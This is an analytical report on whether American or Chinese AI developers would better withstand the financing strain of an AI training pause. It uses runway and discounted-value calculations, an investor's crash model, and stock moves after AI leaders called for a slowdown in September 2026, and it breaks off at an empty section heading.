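# How American and Chinese AI Finance Would Hold Up Under a Pause

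## What would an AI pause stop, and what does it take to last through one?

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training AI models above a set level of capability or computing power. None is in force, but some heads of AI companies want to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, called on developers to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, and over the same weekend traders marked down assets linked to the labs.

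A pause would mainly affect the United States and China, which control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The two countries pay for it differently. American frontier labs, which train some of the world's most capable models, raise money from investors and lenders. The hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, build data centres largely from their own profits. In China, the state steers some of the money, for example through guidance funds, which invest public capital in priority industries and attract private capital alongside it. So even if a pause set the same rules for both countries, one might find it easier to last through.

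### What a halt leaves running

Training is the computation that produces a new model or makes an existing one more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model huge amounts of text, images or sound until it learns their patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, which takes less computing power and a lot of human labour. Inference is running the finished model for users. Most AI revenue comes from inference.

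Labs divide the same chips between training and inference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, splits a lab's computing power among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. In its scenario, a lab at full speed puts 50 per cent into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. These are illustrative inputs, not measurements of any real lab. On these figures, a halt to capability research would free about half of the lab's chips, while customer service and safety research continued. The lab could use the freed chips to serve more customers, rent them out, or keep paying for them while they earn nothing.

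How much a pause would stop depends on where negotiators set the limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft, and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations in a run), requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to rule out another run as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though people could go on using current models. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, because better algorithms can make models more capable without a larger run.

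That last restriction may matter as much to the labs' income as the ban. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Labs could therefore still make some of these gains, and sell better products, under a rule against only the largest pre-training runs, but their products would improve little if the rule also covered post-training and algorithms.

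A lab also doesn't have to lose its researchers during a pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that pauses on its own, stopping either just its frontier training runs or small-scale capability research as well. Its staff would move to product work and to alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. This move would keep the team together and leave the payroll unchanged.

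### Three lengths of pause

The mildest case is a waiting period between model generations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Under the key passage, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a lab with a significantly more capable new model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The rule itself would not stop the lab from selling the new model or training others. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

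Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company will try a 14-day wait and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This first case is therefore barely a pause, and it marks the lower end of the range.

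The second case is a two-year halt that binds both countries and that each can verify. As Gan describes Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Verification has a narrow meaning in such schemes because nobody can yet reliably tell which systems are dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses a proxy, checking that chips are not performing large training runs.

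Plan A's halt lasts five years, but Gan's model suggests why a shorter one may be more realistic. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed training would reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to stay in until month 18.9. If both also commit to matched, verified safety research, that date moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the agreement does not hold even at the start. Gan assumed the national payoffs behind these dates, so two years is a working assumption rather than a forecast.

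The third case has no end date. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until developers can build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safely, which they think could take decades. They accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead.

People disagree about whether development would restart after such a stop. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of an extremely long stoppage is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks recent progress depends on self-reinforcing growth in investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. Grace could well be right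 about the restart, but it could still come too late for investors. A fund that has to repay its backers in ten years would gain little from a restart in fifteen.

### The argument that China would last longer

The worry about unequal staying power, called the asymmetry argument from here on, is a chain of claims. In its strongest form it runs:

1. American AI valuations rest on the profits that investors expect from much better models, far more than on what the labs earn now.
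2. A halt to training removes that progress, or postpones it beyond the date investors had counted on.
3. Investors and lenders move their money elsewhere, and labs that spend more than they earn cannot replace it.
4. Labs fail or merge, their research teams break up, and data-centre projects stop half-built.
5. Chinese state money does not need a financial return, so it stays and keeps paying for researchers and computing capacity.
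6. When training resumes, China has kept more of what it needs and is stronger relative to the United States than when the pause began.

The first two claims have respectable support. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) identified optimism about AI as the main driver of the past year's stock market gains. 董's *巨头喊减速，华尔街急了，谁捡漏？* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, split technology valuations into a layer of earnings and a layer of belief that capabilities will keep rising without limit. It argued that calls for a slowdown hit the second layer but leave the underlying business unchanged. The split is useful because it turns the first claim into a question of how much of a given company's price is belief.

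The third claim is less secure. Woodward and Rogoyski describe labs with more debt relative to income than most other industries would tolerate, but a halt would also remove one of the largest reasons for borrowing. Labs now have to fund both successive research cycles and the capacity to serve growing demand. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that a coordinated slowdown could give them financial breathing room. Demand might also hold up. One commentator cited in 张's *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO* thinks existing models are already productive enough to drive unprecedented demand for inference.

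The closest published version of the whole argument is *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a comment from Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute. In its scenario, which Chatham House calls "only one hypothetical future", investors lose confidence, and American AI companies lay off skilled staff, raise prices and turn towards defence contracts. China is more insulated because its funding mixes state investment, subsidies and private capital, and its developers favour cheap, open models. Those models then spread through markets that American companies have abandoned.

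The Chatham House comment is about a burst bubble, after which investors have concluded that the technology disappointed them, whereas during a pause they would know that a rule was holding it back. If the rule had an end date, they could price in the recovery. A binding pause also stops spending on large training runs in both countries at once, which a crash does not. The Chinese gain that the comment describes is in market share, which does not necessarily leave China better placed to train the next model.

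Chatham House's explanation for the crash, that large language models were hitting a "performance plateau", is also out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that capabilities had kept improving and that more computing power in initial training still helped. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. This progress makes the asymmetry argument somewhat stronger as applied to a pause, because a halt to training would cost investors more now than if models had already stalled.

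### Runway and endurance

Financial endurance, as used here, is the ability to keep researchers, computing capacity and access to money through a pause. For a single company the place to start is its runway, the time it can operate before its cash runs out:

runway in months = cash ÷ (payroll + serving costs + committed payments − revenue)

Everything below the division sign is a monthly amount. Serving costs are what the lab pays for the inference it uses. Committed payments are what it owes regardless of use, such as interest on debt and compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years. If a commitment already covers the chips that serve customers, their cost should count only once. If revenue exceeds the other three items combined, the lab has no cash deficit and its runway is unlimited.

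A hypothetical lab has $30 billion in cash. Each month it takes in $3.5 billion and pays $0.5 billion in wages, $1.5 billion to serve users and $3 billion in commitments. Its deficit is therefore $1.5 billion a month, which gives it a runway of 20 months. It could easily last through a 90-day wait, but it would run out of cash four months before the end of a two-year halt. If monthly revenue fell by $0.5 billion, perhaps because customers saw no new model worth paying more for, the runway would drop to 15 months. If revenue held and suppliers agreed to cut the committed payments by a third, it would rise to 60 months. The runway varies this much because the deficit is a small difference between large sums, so a modest error in any of them can change the result substantially. In an open-ended halt, any amount of cash would eventually run out, so the lab would have to break even or find someone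 willing to cover its losses.

The formula leaves out new money, which is largely what the asymmetry argument is about. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, reaching sixteen times its starting level after two years. That growth requires money for new chips, and the model's baseline gives both countries' research capacity the same growth rate. In Gan's terms, the asymmetry argument is that growth in computing power would slow during a pause in the United States, but would slow less or not at all in China.

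Runway also measures how long a company survives, but a country can lose a company and keep what made it valuable. When a lab goes bankrupt, its data centres remain, and a buyer can take over the chips, the trained models and perhaps most of the staff. So the sixth claim in the chain does not follow directly from the fourth. Much depends on who buys the lab, how fast, and whether the buyer wants to train frontier models again or only serve customers with the old ones. Conversely, a lab might stay solvent for the whole two years by dismissing its training researchers and living off inference revenue, but then have nobody left who knows how to run a large training job when the halt ends.

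## How far might AI valuations fall?

A runway calculation covers only the money a lab already has or earns. What it can raise on top depends on its valuation, which is investors' estimate of all its future profits in today's money. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, because the investor has to wait for it and it may never arrive, so investors discount each year's expected profit:

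value today = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + profit in year 3 ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand. It goes up with interest rates and with risk.

For most large companies, most of this sum comes from profits many years away. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that profits more than ten years away made up about 75 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies (Siddarth S, 2026, *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets*). A halt to training could therefore remove a large part of a company's value even if it left this year's profits untouched.

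### Delay and slower growth

Suppose investors expect an AI company to earn a profit of $10 billion next year. They think its profit will grow by 20 per cent a year until year ten and by 4 per cent a year after that, and they demand a return of 10 per cent. The first ten years of profit are then worth $139 billion today. In year eleven the company earns $53.7 billion. Profit that grows at a constant rate forever is worth the next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth rate. That difference is 6 percentage points here, so the profit from year eleven onward is worth $894 billion in year ten, or $345 billion today. Adding the two parts values the company at $484 billion.

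Suppose a two-year halt holds profit at $10 billion for two extra years, after which growth resumes at the old pace. Investors get the same stream two years late, which is worth $484 billion ÷ 1.1², or $400 billion. Profit from the two flat years adds $17 billion. The company's value falls from $484 billion to $417 billion, a loss of 14 per cent.

If growth after the halt is only 10 per cent a year until the 4 per cent phase begins, the value falls to $223 billion, a loss of 54 per cent. Growth compounds, so the company enters that last phase earning $23.6 billion a year instead of $51.6 billion, and it never makes up the difference. Slower growth without a halt would still cut the value to $248 billion, so it accounts for most of the loss.

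| Case | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | $484 billion | – |
| 90-day halt, then 20% growth | $475 billion | 2% |
| Two-year halt, then 20% growth | $417 billion | 14% |
| Four-year halt, then 20% growth | $362 billion | 25% |
| Two-year halt, then 10% growth | $223 billion | 54% |
| Four-year halt, then 10% growth | $201 billion | 58% |
| Permanent halt, profit flat forever | $100 billion | 79% |

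Doubling the pause from two years to four deepens the fall in valuations by 11 percentage points if growth resumes at full speed, but by only 4 if investors expect slow growth afterwards. In the slow-growth case, investors have already stopped counting on most of the distant profit that a longer pause would postpone.

### One investor's model

In *Financial costs of an AI pause*, Peter McCluskey (2026) tried to estimate how far the whole American stock market might fall. He published his model on his blog on 31 May 2026, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk. He calls himself a stock market speculator and built the model partly out of concern for his own investments. Shares in the memory-chip maker Micron made up about a third of his net worth, and he was selling some of his AI shares each week. He also expects to support a pause by the time one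 is politically feasible.

In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency enforces strict limits for two years from the start of 2028, with a threshold near the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training drops by 90 per cent. Some of the freed computing power goes to inference, because it becomes cheaper. AI capabilities advance at a fifth of their normal speed, other high-performance computing slows by 15 per cent, and robotics continues almost as before. When the halt ends, regulation holds progress to half the unregulated rate.

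McCluskey assumes that markets are mostly rational but briefly overreact, as investors become more cautious and lenders force some of them to sell. In his central estimate, the S&P 500 immediately falls 27.8 per cent and is still down 17.6 per cent after a year.

| Sector | Value before the halt | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
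| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

More than half of the first year's recovery comes from companies outside AI, which regain nearly everything they lost, while the labs regain almost nothing. This is consistent with discounting, since a lab's price depends on future growth, while a hyperscaler also has large existing businesses. Goldman found a milder version of the same pattern, estimating that a one-point cut in expected long-term growth reduces the value of high-growth companies by about 29 per cent and low-growth ones by 10 per cent.

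The total in the table is slightly mislabelled because it includes the frontier labs in the S&P 500, although OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when McCluskey wrote. Without the labs, the immediate fall would be 26 per cent.

The revenue forecasts behind these figures are more useful for judging endurance. In McCluskey's forecast, the labs lose two-thirds of their market value while the industry's revenue hardly falls. AI revenue drops by only 2 per cent in 2028, from $930 billion to $911 billion, then grows by a third in 2029 with the halt still in force. When the halt ends in 2030, revenue is $1.67 trillion, a little under two years behind where it would have been without the halt. By 2040 it is about five and a half years behind, at $26 trillion against $201 trillion. The halt itself causes the first two years of delay, and slower progress afterwards causes the rest.

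### What moves the estimate

McCluskey reran the model with each of six assumptions set lower and higher. The table gives the immediate fall in the S&P 500, with the fall for hyperscalers in brackets.

| Assumption (mildest, central and harshest setting) | Mildest | Central | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth (0.4, 0.7, 0.95) | 22.5% (26.8%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 31.8% (40.4%) |
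| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training (0.25, 0.5, 0.8) | 22.2% (26.3%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 31.2% (38.9%) |
| Yearly growth in available computing power (40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80%) | 24.1% (29.0%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 30.8% (38.4%) |
| Progress after the halt, relative to no regulation (75%, 50%, 30%) | 24.5% (29.5%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 30.3% (37.7%) |
| Length of the halt (1, 2, 4 years) | 27.5% (33.7%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 29.6% (36.7%) |
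| Easy gains still open to AI (few, moderate, many) | 27.1% (33.2%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 28.4% (34.9%) |

The first two rows matter most. The index falls by 18.9 per cent with both at their mildest and by 35.9 per cent with both at their harshest. The second row is close to 董's split between earnings and belief, and negotiators could partly control it. The estimate would be nearer the mild end if they banned only the largest pre-training runs, and nearer the harsh end if the ban also covered post-training and algorithms.

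The length of the halt makes surprisingly little difference. A four-year halt lowers the index by only 2.1 points more than a one-year halt, while varying the rules that follow changes the loss by up to 5.8 points. The worked example suggests this is because every length McCluskey tried is followed by half-speed progress. Even his mildest later rules hold progress to 75 per cent of the unregulated rate, so he never models a halt that ends with a full restart. If progress did fully restart, length would probably matter a good deal more, and the total loss would be smaller.

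The terms of the restart matter at least as much financially as the end date of a pause. A two-year halt with a credible promise of normal development afterwards might lower valuations less than a one-year halt that investors read as the start of permanent restrictions. But that promise would be hard to make credible, because governments that had just halted AI development out of fear would be reluctant to commit two years ahead to resuming it at full speed. McCluskey assumes that investors would have little confidence in such a promise.

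### Growth assumptions

McCluskey warns that his numbers depend on "some fairly arbitrary assumptions". The boldest is that, without a pause, economic growth would reach 30 per cent a year by 2040. This is less his own forecast than his assumption about what markets would believe in 2028, after AI had surprised them in 2027.

Few economists predict anything close to that. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* included a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI is as capable as very good chief executives and robots can run factories. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance of best matching the world in 2030, and their median forecast for growth under it was 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate the American economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050. The AI industry McCluskey describes would alone take in more than three times that amount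 in 2040. Even the model in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, which infers growth from AI companies' spending on the premise that they expect it to pay off, gives average growth of 7 per cent.

The model's starting prices make sense only if investors come to expect explosive growth within about a year. Economists could be much too cautious, given how fast AI has advanced this year, but the prices depend on what investors expect. A pause can only remove growth that is already priced in, so investors would have less to lose if they still expected something like 3.5 per cent.

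Goldman estimates that each percentage point off long-term growth cuts the value of S&P 500 companies by about 15 per cent. A loss of just under two points would therefore produce the 27.8 per cent fall, which does not require growth of 30 per cent a year. Edwards (2025), in *When AI's 'inevitable slowdown' comes it could tank S&P 500's valuation multiple*, reports a somewhat lower figure from an earlier Goldman analysis. It estimated that the index's valuation multiple, the price investors pay per dollar of profit, would fall by 15 to 20 per cent if long-term growth forecasts returned to their early 2023 level. Share prices would drop further if profits fell too. An initial fall of between 15 and 30 per cent therefore looks reasonable for the index, while the sector figures depend more on McCluskey's own judgement.

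A crash on the scale of the early 2000s would be considerably worse than the one McCluskey models. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* puts the loss at about $33 trillion, compared with McCluskey's $20 trillion. The S&P 500 fell by half after the dot-com boom and took seven years to recover, whereas in McCluskey's model it regains more than a third of its loss within a year.

McCluskey's model output includes an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, which is plainly wrong because the market starts at $72 trillion. That loss is 7.5 times the model's figure for lost AI revenue, $111.93 trillion in today's money. Most likely the code multiplies lost revenue by a price-to-sales ratio, which values a company from a single year's sales. The lost revenue is a thirteen-year total, so this would count the same future sales many times. The sector losses add up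 to only $20 trillion, so they must come from a separate calculation or a heavily scaled-down one, and McCluskey does not explain in the post how they relate to the $839.51 trillion figure.

The $112 trillion in lost revenue is easier to reconcile with the other figures. If a fifth of it were profit, the lost profit would be about $22 trillion, close to the fall in the sector table. But about 70 per cent of the lost revenue, before discounting, comes in the last three years of the forecast, 2038 to 2040, when the growth assumption is most extreme.

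### Interest rates and the starting price

McCluskey expects interest rates of roughly 7 per cent in 2029 with a pause and 11 per cent without one. Both figures imply a steep rise, since Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, put the yield on ten-year American government bonds near 5 per cent in November 2026. Lower rates make distant profits worth more, so the gap between the two forecasts reduces the fall in valuations in McCluskey's model. In the worked example, a two-year halt with slow growth causes a loss of 54 per cent if the discount rate stays at 10 per cent, but 44 per cent if the rate drops to 9 per cent after the halt. A four-point difference would reduce the loss much more.

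The usual theory supports McCluskey's view. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so faster expected growth should push interest rates up. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested this using 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell most when a crowdsourced forecast shifted toward faster AI progress in response to the release.

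A pause could raise interest rates if good news about AI lowers them, and shares would then lose the cushion of lower rates, but these releases alone are not enough to establish this. Andrews and Farboodi list several explanations for the fall in rates that are consistent with rising growth expectations, for instance that the gains go to wealthy households who save much of them. Their sample also ends in 2025, and in the more recent industry Croucher describes, most hyperscalers spend more cash than they generate and borrow the difference. Heavier borrowing could push rates up, which the earlier releases did not do.

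McCluskey also assumes that prices before the halt are not a bubble. Economists at the European Central Bank doubt that this assumption is safe. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correction is likely even if investors are rational and the technology succeeds. While a technology is small, investors can spread the risk that it fails. Once the whole economy depends on it, they no longer can, so they demand a higher return and prices fall, unless profits grow fast enough to offset this. On this view, part of the loss that McCluskey attributes to a pause might have happened anyway, though a halt could still bring it forward and make it harder to absorb.

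The starting date matters for the same reason. His $72 trillion is the market's value after the surprises he expects in 2027, so someone who bought shares in 2026 could lose much less than 27.8 per cent of what they paid. Part of the fall would come before the halt, as investors saw it approaching. According to AsiaOne's *Analysts and investors react to AI market rout* (2026), the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5 per cent in one day in November because investors feared regulation and an AI slowdown after the midterm elections.

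### Where the model stops

One of McCluskey's readers objected that investors who sell AI shares move on to the next most promising thing rather than leave the market. The model partly accounts for this, since companies outside AI recover almost fully within a year, but none of them ends up ahead. Some probably would, because a halt would ease investors' fear that AI tools will take business from software companies. That fear was broadly why the S&P 500's software and services companies had lost about 17 per cent for the year by late April 2026. If the non-AI part of the index were up 5 per cent one year into the halt, the total loss would be about 15 per cent instead of 17.6.

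This would do little to help the labs, because the money would go to somebody else. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a lab to raise new cash, though it doesn't reduce the cash the lab already has. A lab that has lost 69 per cent of its value must sell about three times as large a stake to raise the same sum, and existing owners may refuse. How soon this becomes a problem depends on how long the lab's cash will last.

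The model includes no Chinese companies. McCluskey's agency is international, so Chinese developers would face the same limits and lose much of the same expected growth, and shareholders in listed Chinese AI companies would presumably mark down their shares too. His estimates support the claim that a halt would sharply reduce American valuations, but they don't measure how much more it would reduce them than Chinese ones, or how much a fall in share prices would affect developers that rely on state funding.

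## What did markets do when AI leaders called for a slowdown?

McCluskey had to assume how far shares would fall, because no government has ever halted AI training. The closest thing to a direct test was Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Investors sold chipmakers' shares heavily, bought shares in some of their customers, and left most other shares alone.

### The weekend and the Monday

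Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, expressed support, as did Altman and Musk, according to *AI 减速倡议没能砸垮芯片股*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The same day, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public.

By Sunday evening in China, traders were selling chip shares outside the regular exchanges. Nvidia was down 2.2 per cent in that trading and the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix 4.6 per cent, according to 证券时报's *深夜全线跳水，AI芯片重大变数，后市怎么走？* (2026). President Trump played down the need for his government to restrain AI. So when New York opened, investors knew that the heads of several leading labs wanted to slow down but that the American government did not.

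| Share or index | Fall at the close, 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japanese investor in OpenAI) | 10.7% |
| SK Hynix | 6.4% |
| ASML (Dutch maker of chipmaking machines), Amsterdam | 6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 5.9% |
| Micron | 5.3% |
| AMD | 4.4% |
| Samsung Electronics | 4.1% |
| Nvidia | 3.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 0.6% |
| S&P 500 | 0.5% |

Published figures for the day differ slightly. Some outlets reported that Nvidia fell 3.3 per cent, while 第一财经's *多只A股AI芯片公司股价走高* (2026) gives 3.36 per cent at the close. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that SoftBank fell 13 per cent. That was probably a low during the day, since the Associated Press's closing report, Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), gives 10.7 per cent. ASML has two correct figures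 because it trades in both Amsterdam and New York, and New York stayed open for hours after Amsterdam closed. Its American-listed shares fell 7.25 per cent.

The chip and AI hardware industry lost more than $500 billion in market value worldwide, by one estimate (樊, 2026, *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*). Yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Choe reports that Intuit, which makes tax software, rose 5.5 per cent, and Autodesk, which makes design software, rose 7.8 per cent. Both had fallen earlier on fears of AI competition.

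Some of the biggest spenders on AI rose too. During the morning Alphabet gained almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 and Meta 1.4, while Amazon lost 1.6, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that hyperscalers might gain because they have to keep building data centres while AI improves quickly, but can stop and collect the income from what they already own if progress slows. The gains apparently lasted, since communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed 2.79 per cent higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

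Hyperscalers' shares rose on 14 September, although McCluskey's model has them losing 34 per cent in a pause. He may be too pessimistic, but more likely investors expected a much milder slowdown than the halt he models, one that would save hyperscalers money on construction without losing them many customers. A full halt would also end the labs' demand for the training capacity they rent from hyperscalers.

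### The Chinese reaction

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed in September, so the clearest share-price evidence for companies whose main business is developing models came from Hong Kong. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, fell more than 10 per cent during the day and closed 9.08 per cent down. Its rival MiniMax closed 6.52 per cent down, according to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI, had smaller early losses, opening nearly 2 per cent and a little over 1 per cent lower respectively, according to 格隆汇's *港股早评* (2026), a Hong Kong market report.

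On the mainland, the losses were largest among companies that supply the worldwide data-centre boom. Innolight, which makes the optical parts that connect chips and sells many of them abroad, fell 5.72 per cent, and its competitor Eoptolink fell 4.99 per cent. 魏 (2026) calculated in *AI“口头放缓”引担忧，A股光模块三巨头市值单日蒸发近千亿* that these two and a third optical company lost a combined 97 billion yuan of market value. The memory-chip maker CXMT fell 3.95 per cent.

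Chinese AI chip designers did better. 钛媒体 reports that most mainland semiconductor shares rose on the 14th. During trading on the 15th, Cambricon was up 4.6 per cent, Enflame 7 per cent and Hong Kong-listed Biren 6.2 per cent. Chinese customers buy these companies' chips in place of foreign ones, and 魏 argues that this demand would hold up even if training slowed abroad.

The rise has other possible causes. Two Chinese ministries had just published a plan for the electronics industry up to 2030, promising a large increase in computing supply, and Trump had publicly rejected the slowdown. Mainland technology shares were also cheap by recent standards. The STAR 50, an index of these shares, had fallen about 31 per cent from its July peak to its low on 11 September, the day before the essay, according to 魏's *科创50权重股普跌指数创阶段新低，科技股或由估值驱动向盈利驱动转向* (2026). Part of the gain on the 15th was lost by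 the close, according to 第一财经日报's *全球AI资产受挫，A股国产科技链逆市翻红* (2026).

This is mixed evidence for the asymmetry argument. Investors marked down Chinese model developers at least as much as American chipmakers, so being Chinese did not protect a company that depends on private capital. Chinese chip designers look more sheltered, because their customers have a reason to buy from them regardless of what happens to American AI training. None of these prices measure how state funds would behave.

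### From a price to a probability

Economists use event studies to work out what investors learned from a piece of news. They compare prices just before and just after it, and try to remove the effect of everything else that happened. If the news is about a possible pause, then approximately:

fall in price = rise in the perceived chance of a pause × loss if the pause comes

Suppose a share is worth $100 if there is never a pause and $44 if there is one. That 56 per cent loss is McCluskey's central estimate for semiconductors. Investors who think a pause is impossible will pay $100. If they come to think it has a 6 per cent chance, they will pay 0.94 × $100 + 0.06 × $44, or $96.64. Nvidia fell by the same 3.36 per cent on 14 September, so on this reading the weekend's news raised the perceived chance of a pause by six percentage points. The starting probability makes little difference. If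 investors had already put the chance at 10 per cent, the same fall would imply a rise of 5.7 points.

The same calculation gives different answers for other assets.

| Asset | Fall on 14 September | McCluskey's loss in a pause | Implied rise in the chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.48% | 27.8% | 1.7 points |
| Nvidia | 3.36% | 56.2% | 6.0 points |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 5.86% | 56.2% | 10.4 points |

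These figures can't all be right, because they all estimate the same chance of a pause. The chip index gives the highest figure, and it is a better match than Nvidia for an estimate about the whole semiconductor industry. The rise in some hyperscalers' shares would imply that a pause had become less likely. The most natural explanation is that investors mainly expected fewer future chip orders, which a modest slowdown could cause without a pause.

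The assumed loss is also uncertain. McCluskey measured his 56 per cent loss from the higher prices he expects in late 2027. If a pause would cut Nvidia's September 2026 price by only 28 per cent, the implied rise doubles to 12 points.

The proposal was mild, however, which is a reason to lower the estimate. Amodei wrote that under his plan "Progress will still seem fast", and Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a moratorium on training. Suppose the essay made a mild slowdown 20 points more likely, and such a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 10 per cent. That would account for 2 points of the 3.36 per cent fall, and the remaining 1.36 points would mean that a full halt became only 2.4 points more likely. The six-point figure therefore illustrates the method, and the true change could easily have been half or double that.

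### What else happened that day

Chip shares were volatile before anyone called for a slowdown. On Thursday 10 September, Intel fell 5.63 per cent and Micron nearly 5 per cent, almost the same as their losses on Monday the 14th. American chip shares as a group were already 14 per cent below their June high, according to 财联社's *“AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何？* (2026). But the selling on the Monday was unusually widespread. The chip index fell 5.86 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on the Thursday, and none of its heavyweight members rose.

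Rising oil prices and interest rates were also hurting shares. Fighting in the Middle East had pushed oil above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly reached 5 per cent, and traders saw an 88 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday. Higher rates probably made the chip losses worse, but they don't explain why software companies rose, since those companies' share prices also depend on profits far in the future. The split between winners and losers is therefore better evidence of a reaction to the essay than the size of any one fall.

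SoftBank's fall is a poor measure of how markets reacted to the calls for a slowdown, because investors learned the same weekend that OpenAI had postponed its listing. The listing would have given SoftBank a chance to turn its OpenAI stake into cash.

A share sale alone could account for nearly all of Zhipu's fall. On Sunday the company announced that it was raising about $5 billion, partly through a convertible bond (debt that investors can exchange for shares) and partly by selling new shares at HK$714 each. That was 9.96 per cent below Friday's close of HK$793 (吕, 2026, *港股大模型双雄大跌*). When a company sells shares at a discount, the market price often moves towards the sale price, because few people will pay much more than others just paid. Zhipu closed on Monday at HK$721, 1 per cent above the sale price.

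MiniMax's fall is easier to interpret because the company announced no share sale that weekend. If Zhipu's shares would otherwise have fallen as much as MiniMax's, the sale explains about two and a half percentage points of their drop. But MiniMax had raised money in July and was still spending far more on research than it earned, so Zhipu's announcement may have reminded investors that MiniMax would need more cash too.

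Trump's refusal probably made the fall smaller, because a binding pause would need his government's support. Prices show only the net effect. If the essay raised the perceived chance of a pause by eight percentage points and the refusal lowered it by two, Nvidia's shares would move by the same amount as if the essay alone had raised it by six. Amodei's warning that AI was advancing faster than expected may also have limited the fall, since rapid progress is good for companies that expect to sell AI.

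### The rebound and the brokers

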